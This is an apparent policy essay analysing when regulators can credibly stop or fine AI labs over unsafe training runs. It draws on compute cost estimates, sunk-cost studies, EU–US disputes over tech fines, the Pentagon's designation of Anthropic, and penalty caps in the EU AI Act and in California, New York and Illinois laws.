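The largest sums that AI companies announce are for chips and buildings, which a stop order on one run would leave intact. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's expense for all computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was much smaller, at $8.945 billion, or about $49 million a day. Revenue in that period was $16.286 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

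A single run accounts for a small part of such totals. The research group Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates, though they concern models from 2024 and 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. A final run is the one that produces the model a company releases. The last column below is the product of the two before it and covers all final runs in the period combined.

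| Company and period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu could only place the cost of one MiniMax video model between $5 million and $51 million, and that model makes up about 40% of the company's total. OpenAI's total has also grown since then, to about $9 billion in 2025 by Epoch AI's projection.

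Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, and the true cost is probably well inside that range. Runs in 2026 may cost several times as much. Even a $5 billion run would be less than 1% of the $567 billion that Anthropic may spend.

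The rest of the research budget pays for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never releases. Whether this spending should count toward a model's cost depends on what the figure is for. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that laws with cost thresholds should count all of it, including discarded versions, so that developers can't understate a model's cost. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of the stronger model that helped to train it.

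A regulator deciding whether to stop a run needs to count costs differently. The money for experiments is already spent when the final run begins, but the lab keeps what it learned and can use it in the next model. A stop order destroys that value only if the lessons don't apply to any other model. The early spending still affects the crossover. If experiments make up most of a project's cost, a regulator that first looks at the project when the final run begins may find that most of the money is gone and that finishing is cheap. The invented example leaves this out because it starts counting at the beginning of the run.

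Chips have plenty of other uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A lab with no use for its chips could therefore probably find another company that had one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by moving computing power away from research on making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

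The lab can't recover the computing time it has used or the time staff spent on the run, although staff keep their skills. It would lose its lead over competitors only if the run stopped, so that loss is a future cost of stopping, even though it is often counted as a sunk cost. Both the lab and the regulator should consider it.

### Checkpoints and second attempts

Labs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model and whatever else they need to resume training. A lab ordered to pause can save a checkpoint, use the chips for something else and continue later, so the order delays the model without destroying the work. If a flaw entered the model partway through training, the lab can go back to the last checkpoint before the flaw and repeat only the training done after that checkpoint.

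Suppose the lab in the invented example began using prohibited material after spending 3, and the regulator finds out when the lab has spent 4. Going back to a checkpoint from before the lab used the material costs an extra 1. Even if the lab also has to pay 2 for late safeguards, the public gets 9 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 5, compared with 2 from forbearance. The regulator would therefore order the lab to go back, and the lab would comply because it would still gain 4. Good checkpoints make some otherwise unrepairable flaws repairable, so a regulator might reasonably require labs to keep them.

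If the flaw was there from the beginning, the lab would have to start again. The crossover at 2 assumes that stopping a run leaves the public with no model. But a new, safe run would be worth 9 − 5 − 1.5 = 2.5 to the public and 1.5 to the lab, so a stopped lab would start one if the law allowed it. Stopping the old run is then worth 2.5 to the regulator instead of 0, and the crossover moves from 2 to 4.5.

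With 4 already spent, the regulator prefers a stop order (2.5) to forbearing (2), so the order is credible. It is also heavy enough to deter. A lab that has to start again ends up with −4 + 1.5 = −2.5, so with a 50% chance of detection a violation earns it 0.25 on average, compared with 1.5 for complying. But if the delay harms the public by more than 0.5, the regulator goes back to forbearing. The credibility of a stop order may therefore depend less on how much the lab has spent than on how long a replacement would take.

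### What a delay costs

Anthropic has provided some evidence of what a lab loses by waiting before a run. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

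Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, judged the effect on AI progress to be much smaller. The company's other research continues during the six-week delay. In the model used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. By contrast, the group estimates that if Anthropic always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

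Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both may be right. A lab can lose six weeks in the race to release its next model while losing little of its research progress. If that is typical, a pause before a run does the lab fairly little harm, so a regulator should find it easy to insist on one, but it would be a weak punishment. Its value would come from the safeguards the lab added during the pause.

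The financial cost is harder to judge. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour costs $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million over six weeks, but the lab loses that much only if every chip sits idle. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would use the computing power for later stages of their training. In that case, the delay would cost even less. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. The announcement also contained proposals for legislation, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay alone, but investors evidently didn't see it as a disaster.

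Anthropic chose the date and had time to plan. An unexpected order in the middle of a run would probably cost more, because engineers would need time to find other work for the chips and customers might already be waiting for the model.

### Do people ignore sunk costs?

So far the lab's managers have ignored the money they have already spent, but many people take such spending into account. In one of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined running an airline company that could develop a plane invisible to radar, just after a competitor had brought out a better one. When the company had already spent 90% of a $10 million budget on the plane, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the rest. When it had spent nothing and was deciding whether to spend its last $1 million on the plane, only 10 of 60 chose to spend it. The second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be inferior,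 so Arkes and Blumer repeated that version with $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

The students were making imaginary decisions, and studies with real stakes have produced weaker or even opposite results. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios, but when they paid participants according to their choices, a larger initial investment made people less likely to continue. Arkes and Blumer also found, in a field study, that people who paid full price for a theatre season ticket attended more plays in the first half of the season than people who received a discount. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that a higher price may have suggested better plays. To avoid this problem, they ran an online experiment in which 1,806 people paid a randomly chosen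 price to enter a counting task. Paying $2 more kept people at the task only about 1.1 minutes longer, when the average was nearly 14 minutes.

Company managers are a closer comparison to an AI lab. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more for the same business. Buyers that had paid more because of these market rises were less likely to sell the business later. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of these cost changes reduced the rate of sales by 8% to 9%. The effect shrank by 30% to 50% once the chief executive who had made the purchase left, which suggests that it was partly tied to that person.

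This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence because it concerns real decisions by experienced people about large sums. But the effect is modest, and the evidence comes from mergers, not training runs. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also argues that the convincing examples mostly involve organisations and probably have other causes, such as competition. A lab that refuses to abandon a run may fear that a competitor will overtake it, rather than be swayed by what it has already spent.

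If a lab's managers do honour sunk costs, they will resist a stop order longer than the payoffs justify. Suppose, as a further invented assumption, that abandoning a run feels to them like losing an extra quarter of what they have spent. With 4 spent, they would stop only if the fine were above 8, instead of above 7. They may also be too optimistic about the model. In another version of the airline experiment, students whose company had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. A regulator might therefore do better to deal with a board or an executive who had no part in starting the run.

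Officials can make the same mistake. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton argued that ending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an unfinished canal project, after an investment of $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling" of taxpayers' money. If regulators gave the lab's spending as much weight as the managers in the last example do, they would let an unsafe run finish once the lab had spent 1.6, instead of 2. They may give it less weight because the money is the lab's and not the taxpayers', unless they approved the run themselves.

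## What stopping a lab costs the regulator

The lab's past spending affects the regulator only by making the model cheaper to finish. The regulator must still count what it would itself lose by issuing a stop order, because that loss hasn't happened yet. In the invented example, this shutdown cost is 8, because the public gives up a model worth 9 and saves the 1 needed to finish it. The example leaves out lawsuits, military uses, retaliation by other governments and the loss of the lab's voluntary help. Some of these can be large, and different regulators bear them.

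### Who bears which part

Users lose most when a regulator withdraws a model they already depend on. Anthropic's customers paid it about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. They presumably valued the service at more than that, although a shutdown would offset some of the loss by freeing computing power for other uses. Stopping a training run leaves the lab's earlier models on sale, so the public loses only the improvement the new model would have brought. A regulator should therefore find it easier to stop a run than to withdraw the finished model a few months later.

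Falls in share prices are easy to count twice, because a lab's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and the 8 already includes the lab's profits from this model. The additional loss comes from other companies that invest less because they fear similar orders. Companies have an interest in exaggerating this danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the race between nations to build AI, cites a 2023 warning by OpenAI's chief executive that the company might leave the European Union over its rules. OpenAI still operates there. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a voluntary six-week delay, though a compulsory and permanent stop would probably alarm investors more.

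A national government that stops a lab may also lose tools for its armed forces and intelligence services. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) lists intelligence collection, cyber operations, autonomous systems and logistics among the advantages of leading in AI. A state attorney general, who has no military responsibilities, would feel little of this loss.

Governments also depend on what labs choose to tell them. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 that created a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators and ruled out mandatory licensing. A lab under a stop order could leave such a scheme, and officials would then know less about its next model. Voluntary help can go further than sharing models. Anthropic gave only a handful of critical-infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it says can find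 and exploit unknown software flaws, and committed $100 million to help them protect their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator had the authority to demand this restraint.

A lab is likely to fight a stop order harder in court than a fine. Late in the hypothetical run, the lab would save 7 by defeating the order and only 0.6 by defeating the fine, so it would spend far more on lawyers to fight the order. For a small state office, defending the order in court may be the heaviest burden of stopping a lab.

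The next table gives rough judgements of how the shutdown cost would fall on three regulators acting against an American lab.

| Part of the cost | State attorney general | European Commission | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost services | One state's residents and agencies | Users in the EU | Users nationwide, federal agencies |
| Lost profits and investment | Small, unless the lab is in the state | Small | Large |
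| Military and intelligence use | Almost none | Small, and mostly borne by member states | Large |
| Ground lost to foreign rivals | Shared with the whole country | Possibly a gain for European developers | Large |
| Retaliation | Federal attempts to override state law | Tariffs and trade restrictions | Small |
| Litigation | Heavy for a small office | Moderate | Moderate |
| Lost cooperation and information | Moderate | Moderate | Large, where sharing is voluntary |

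The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore has less reason than the US government to protect an American lab. Suppose the hypothetical lab is American, and all the harm and benefits to other people fall in Europe. A European regulator that ignores the lab's profits gets 1 − 6 = −5 from forbearance when nobody can repair the flaw, and 0 from a stop order. The stop order is credible unless the regulator expects to lose more than 5 through American retaliation. A fine is easier to deter because it brings in 0.6 and costs 0.1 to collect, so an expected loss of just over 0.5 is enough to prevent it.

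### American retaliation for European fines

Since 2025, the European Commission has repeatedly fined American technology companies while the US government has threatened tariffs. Most of these fines concerned competition. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest online platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. In July the EU and the United States made a trade deal that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

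Under the deal, the United States was to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%. The European Commission delayed a fine on Google over advertising technology while it waited for that cut. Insurance Journal (2025) cites unnamed sources who blamed the delay on questions from the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, about a decision by the competition chief, Teresa Ribera. The chairman of Germany's Monopolies Commission said competition policy must not become "a pawn of the Trump administration".

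The two commissioners were concerned with different losses. Any fine would go to public budgets, whereas the tariff hurt carmakers and their workers. The fine was eventually set at €2.95 billion. A tariff difference of 12.5 percentage points costs more than that each year once annual European car exports to the United States exceed about €24 billion.

Ribera had planned to announce the fine on Monday, September 1, but the Commission did not impose it until that Friday, four days later. *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reports that President Trump threatened an investigation the same day under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government answer unfair foreign trade practices with tariffs and other restrictions.

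American officials then linked the dispute to other trade issues. In November they offered to deal with the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium once the EU had found a more "balanced approach" to its digital rules (Euronews, 2025). In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under another law (Fortune, 2025). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The companies USTR named include the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, so retaliation could also hurt one of Europe's few alternatives to American models.

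The next fine on Google took longer. heise's *Halt of Google fine?* relays reports that the Commission had planned to announce it in March 2026, but that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, suspended it. Ribera "categorically denied" giving in to American pressure, according to Agence Europe. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that he was discussing the DMA with the Commission. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, quotes him saying that such talks were happening "really for the first time ever".

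On July 23 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how businesses could point customers to cheaper offers outside its app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Greer responded the same day that real dialogue was possible only "during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). Trump announced a Section 301 investigation a day later. The Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines*, 2026).

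Trump also promised that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that a new investigation would take months, and that he had carried out some earlier tariff threats and retreated from others. Tariffs raise costs for American importers too, so the Commission can ask whether he would carry out these threats, just as a lab can ask whether a regulator would enforce a stop order. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that USTR proposed the tariff in November 2026 on the ground that 14 economies had built up too much manufacturing capacity. It is hard to say how much, if at all, the technology fines have raised US tariffs on European goods.

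The effect on enforcement is also uncertain. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026) compares DMA documents from before and after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Monthly output rose by 18%, but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. These rates imply about 14 decisions in the 10.5 months before the inauguration and 14 in the 16.5 months after it, so few that the gap could easily be chance. The database is also selective, and the work may have changed as the law matured. Küsters treats the pattern as consistent with political influence but not as proof of it.

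Küsters also explains that the Commission may choose the order of its cases but may not let a confirmed violation go for reasons outside the DMA, such as trade. The record since 2025 roughly fits this rule, because the Commission delayed fines and then imposed them. A delay does fairly little damage to a fine, but it can make a stop order useless. If the reports about March are right, the second Google fine came about four months late, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in three to five and a half months. A lab could therefore finish so much of a run while commissioners argued about tariffs that stopping it would no longer make sense.

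The Commission faces the same pressures in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Its record gives a lab good reason to expect a fine eventually, but little evidence of whether the Commission would issue a stop order. Ordering the withdrawal of a leading American model would provoke Washington more than any of these fines did and take a service away from Europeans.

### Substitutes for the missing model

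The example so far assumes that nothing replaces a stopped model, but in practice many customers would move to another lab. Suppose rivals' models would replace a share r of the lost value of 9. If the flaw can't be repaired, a stop order is then worth 9r instead of 0, while forbearance is still worth 2. The regulator therefore prefers to stop the run when r exceeds two ninths, or about 22%.

This makes the stop order credible, and the order was always severe enough to deter. Any further loss to the regulator raises the share of the lost value that rivals must replace for the order to be credible. If retaliation and lawsuits reduce the regulator's payoff by 1, that share is a third.

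Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the 22% threshold is easy to meet for most uses. Rivals would need enough chips to serve the new customers, but the stopped lab's suppliers could rent them some. Hospitals and government agencies would take longer to switch, because they have to test a new model and adapt their systems to it.

The substitutes must also be safer than the model they replace. If rivals' models had the same flaw and also did 6 of harm for every 9 of value, a stop order would be worth only 3r, and rivals would have to replace two thirds of the value before the regulator preferred to issue one.

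Some of the cheapest substitutes are Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting such models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

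A regulator that shares this view won't count Chinese models as substitutes. Suppose rivals could replace 40% of the value lost by stopping a run, half of that with Chinese models. A regulator that counted all the substitutes would stop the run, but one that excluded the Chinese models would count only 20% and let it continue. Building up American open models, as the chairs also recommend, would therefore make stop orders against American labs more credible, whether or not anyone intends that.

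### Weights that nobody can recall

A stop order is also less useful if it no longer prevents the harm. A lab that sells access to a model through its own computers can switch the model off. But nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, as Just Security notes of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Theft of the weights creates a similar problem on a smaller scale.

Suppose someone has stolen the invented model's weights and will cause 3 of the 6 units of expected harm whatever happens to the lab. Forbearance is still worth 2, because that total already includes the thief's share. A stop order is now worth −3, because the public loses the model and still suffers the thief's harm. The regulator would now prefer to stop the lab only if rivals replaced more than 56% of the lost value, up from 22%.

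If a lab publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the model after the regulator orders the lab to stop, so the order takes less from them and protects them less. A careless lab could release its weights early for this reason. The regulator could still fine the lab, because a fine doesn't depend on getting the model back. The public usually has no copies of a model during its training run, which is another reason to act before the model is finished.

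### Making a lab hard to replace

A lab can also lower r, the share that rivals can replace. It can sign long contracts, build its model into customers' software and make customers' data hard to move. In the invented example, suppose these measures lower r from 30% to 20%. The value of a stop order to the regulator falls from 2.7 to 1.8, which is less than the value of forbearance. The lab can then break the rule and earn 3 instead of complying and earning 1.5, so the measures are worth up to 1.5 to it.

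It is difficult to prove that a lab made itself hard to replace on purpose, because simply making a good product has the same effect. Regulators can act on the result without proving intent. The DMA already requires the platforms it covers to let users move their data and to open messaging services to competitors. Similar rules for AI models would make it easier for a regulator to order a lab to stop later, though the American reaction to the DMA suggests that the rules themselves would provoke opposition.

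People have discussed this dependence mostly by asking whether AI companies are "too big to fail", a phrase from bank rescues. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop" could help finance data centres. She soon said the company was not seeking one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one of the country's at least five major frontier companies failed, others would take its place.

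Sacks's argument about substitutes applies to stop orders as well as bankruptcies, except that a bankrupt lab's model can keep running under a new owner, while a stop order removes it. Some labs might therefore be safe to let fail but still expensive to stop.

The argument also assumes that only one company is in trouble. In 2026 the concern shifted towards dependence on the industry as a whole. Just Security argues that a government that declines to regulate the leading labs still depends on them and "remains at their mercy". Koonin expects doctors, farmers, software developers and teachers to resist any lasting limit on AI development. A regulator might stop one lab out of five with little disruption, but if all five had taken the same shortcut, there would be no substitutes. Labs that expect this have a reason to copy one another's violations.

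### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic, even though it used the company's AI model, Claude, and stood to lose from doing so. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work.

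Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

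The case is a clear exception to the idea that a government will not act against a lab it relies on. Dependence may have encouraged the measure, since the government objected to a supplier being able to change or limit a tool the military used. A lab that tries to protect itself by becoming indispensable to the armed forces could provoke the same reaction.

But the government was either punishing a lab for insisting on limits, if the California court is right, or protecting its own supply, if the appeals court is right. Neither amounts to enforcing a safety rule. The designation was also much less severe than a stop order, because it left Anthropic free to train models and sell them to other customers. The Pentagon's own loss was limited because it could turn to other American labs. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials will accept some loss in a dispute they care about, but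 it gives little reason to think they would destroy a nearly finished model because its training was unsafe.

### Competition with China

The greatest harm to the US government from shutting down an American lab may be that the lab would fall behind Chinese rivals. Koonin argues that a country puts itself at a strategic disadvantage if it accepts binding limits while its adversaries ignore them. Other countries can't easily check whether China is complying, because a training run looks much like any other large computation, and people can copy model weights in seconds. He adds that open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian states could choose whether to comply.

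This argument has already influenced policy. Koonin reports that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. In the invented example, suppose that losing ground to China adds 3 to the public's loss from stopping a run. With no substitutes, the regulator would then stop an unrepairable run only if the expected harm exceeded 11, instead of 8.

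Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and disputes the three assumptions behind it. Abiri doubts that speed produces a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri also doubts that regulation slows innovation much, and argues, partly from evidence on environmental regulation, that clear rules often help companies. Finally, Abiri disputes that winning without safeguards makes a country safer, because it may spread tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourage labs to release systems they can't control. Abiri adds that Chinese developers face rules too, since China dropped a plan for blanket licensing in 2023 but kept compulsory security assessments.

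The evidence on innovation supports requiring safeguards more than it supports stop orders, because companies can adapt to a rule they know in advance but a lab can't adapt to losing a finished run. The argument about short leads applies better to stop orders. If Chinese labs would have caught up within months, the country loses at most months of advantage when a run is stopped. That loss could still matter a great deal if AI systems were about to take over much of the research that produces their successors, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

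Koonin and Abiri agree that AI capabilities spread fast. Koonin concludes that no country can control which capabilities exist, while Abiri concludes that no country gains much by abandoning safety to get them first. Which conclusion matters more to a regulator depends on the source of the harm. If the danger is that criminals anywhere will use a new capability, stopping one American lab only delays it. But a stop order does prevent that lab's model from escaping its developer's control or failing in a hospital, even if a Chinese lab soon builds something equally capable.

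The argument about China is also much stronger against halting the whole American industry than against stopping one lab. If another American company is only a few months behind, it can take the lead, and the country loses those months at most. The government would have more to fear if the lab it stopped were far ahead of every other American developer.

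## The penalties in law and the chance of being caught

The penalties in the game so far have been invented, but four laws now set real ones for frontier labs: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in Illinois. Only the first two applied in December 2026. SB 53 took effect on January 1 that year, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models on August 2. The New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027, according to a comparison of all four by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

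| Law | Punishable acts | Heaviest penalty | Who decides | Reach over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access, ignoring a requested measure | Fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market | European Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | Indirect, through models meant for the EU market |
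| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the lab's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, who must sue | Only if the lab's framework makes promises about training |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, plus developing a model without a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Attorney general; a state office for disclosure statements | As in California, plus the disclosure statement |
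| Illinois Act | As in New York, plus failing to obtain a yearly audit from 2028 | As in New York | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for disclosure statements | As in New York |

None of these laws lets an official order a lab to end a training run. Some proposals would create that power, but the closest power now in force is the EU's power to keep a model off its market.

### What the European Commission can do

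Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models. It may also fine a company that gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. These measures include reducing a serious risk, restricting sales of the model, and withdrawing or recalling it.

Article 93 calls this a power to "request" measures. If a lab refuses, these articles provide for a fine, so the credibility of the threat of withdrawal depends partly on the size of the fine. A lab that would lose more by withdrawing its model than by paying the fine might prefer to pay, though it could expect another fine if it kept refusing. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them.

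In July 2026, the Commission gave itself the power to act faster. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs an initial finding that the lab broke the rules, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. Such an order resembles a repair order, because the lab can fix the problem and then release the model. Europeans would get the model late rather than lose it entirely, which makes the order far more credible than a permanent withdrawal.

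Fines take longer. The lab must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission can impose the fine up to five years after the violation. Investigative steps restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless the case goes to court. The delay does little to hinder collection, but a fine imposed years later cannot affect a training run that lasts a few months.

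It is uncertain how far the Act covers training. METR writes that the Act's safety duties bind companies that expect to train a large enough model and sell it in the EU, so a lab has to think about them before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research could argue that the Act did not apply.

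### Broken promises in American law

SB 53, by contrast, prescribes almost no safeguards of its own, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If a lab promises safeguards during training and leaves them out, it breaks the law.

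The lab writes these promises itself and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A lab that finds a promise too burdensome can therefore drop it without penalty instead of breaking it. Public criticism may discourage this, but the attorney general could do little about it.

New York and Illinois laws come slightly closer to covering the training run itself. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. New York has a similar rule, and the penalty for ignoring it is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for at most 165 days. A run of that length without a statement would cost a lab $165,000,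 about what Anthropic spent on computing every five minutes in the first half of 2026.

All of these penalties are discretionary. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" impose a fine, and New York's office "may, after notice and hearing" impose its daily penalty. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty and nothing obliges the attorney general to do so, even though the law says that a developer that breaks it "shall be subject to a civil penalty". Illinois also leaves enforcement to its attorney general alone (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In the notation used earlier, each law sets F but leaves q, the chance that the regulator imposes the penalty, to an official's later choice.

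### Which caps could deter

The AI Act's cap on fines rises with a company's turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind the current turnover of a lab that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. If the second half only equals the first, its turnover for the year will be about $32.6 billion, and the largest fine the Commission could impose on it in 2027 will be about $980 million.

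A lab's gain from a violation is harder to estimate. One rough stand-in is the cost of a six-week delay for safety work, about $200 million if a cluster of 100,000 chips sits idle. The table compares this with several penalties, including those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's maximum penalty as 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The dollar amounts for these penalties assume a run costing $1.2 billion, the high end of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

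| Penalty | Maximum | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a gain of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, no disclosure statement for 165 days | $165,000 | Not enough even if certain |
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | Not enough even if certain |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | Not enough even if certain |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $120 million | Not enough even if certain |
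| SB 1047 (vetoed), later violation | $360 million | 56% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $32.6 billion | $980 million | 20% |

The state penalties would not deter this violation even if the lab were certain to pay. California's cap applies to each violation, so a court could impose a larger total by counting every broken promise separately, but it would have to find more than 200 of them to deter the lab. Penalties of this size suit duties that cost little to perform, such as publishing a framework or filing a report on time. A lab publicly found to have broken its word might also lose more from the reaction of customers and investors than from the fine.

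State legislators started with larger penalties. California legislators lowered the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York cut its caps tenfold, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original amounts would not have deterred the $200 million violation either. A penalty that rises with the cost of computing, as in SB 1047, at least grows with the size of the run.

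The AI Act's cap is in a different range, but it would not deter every violation. In the invented example, the lab saves $1.5 billion by leaving out the safeguards, so a fine of $0.98 billion would not deter it even if the lab were certain to pay. Combined with a repair order costing $2 billion, the fine would deter the lab once the chance of detection passed about 50%. Closing the European market to the model would add another $2 billion to the penalty if Europe accounted for a quarter of the model's value to the lab.

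### Firms that cannot pay

Raising a cap helps only up to a point, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit, mainly for accident liability, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm that might cause harm greater than its assets can ignore the part it could not pay for. It therefore takes too little care, engages in dangerous activities too often, and has little reason to buy full insurance.

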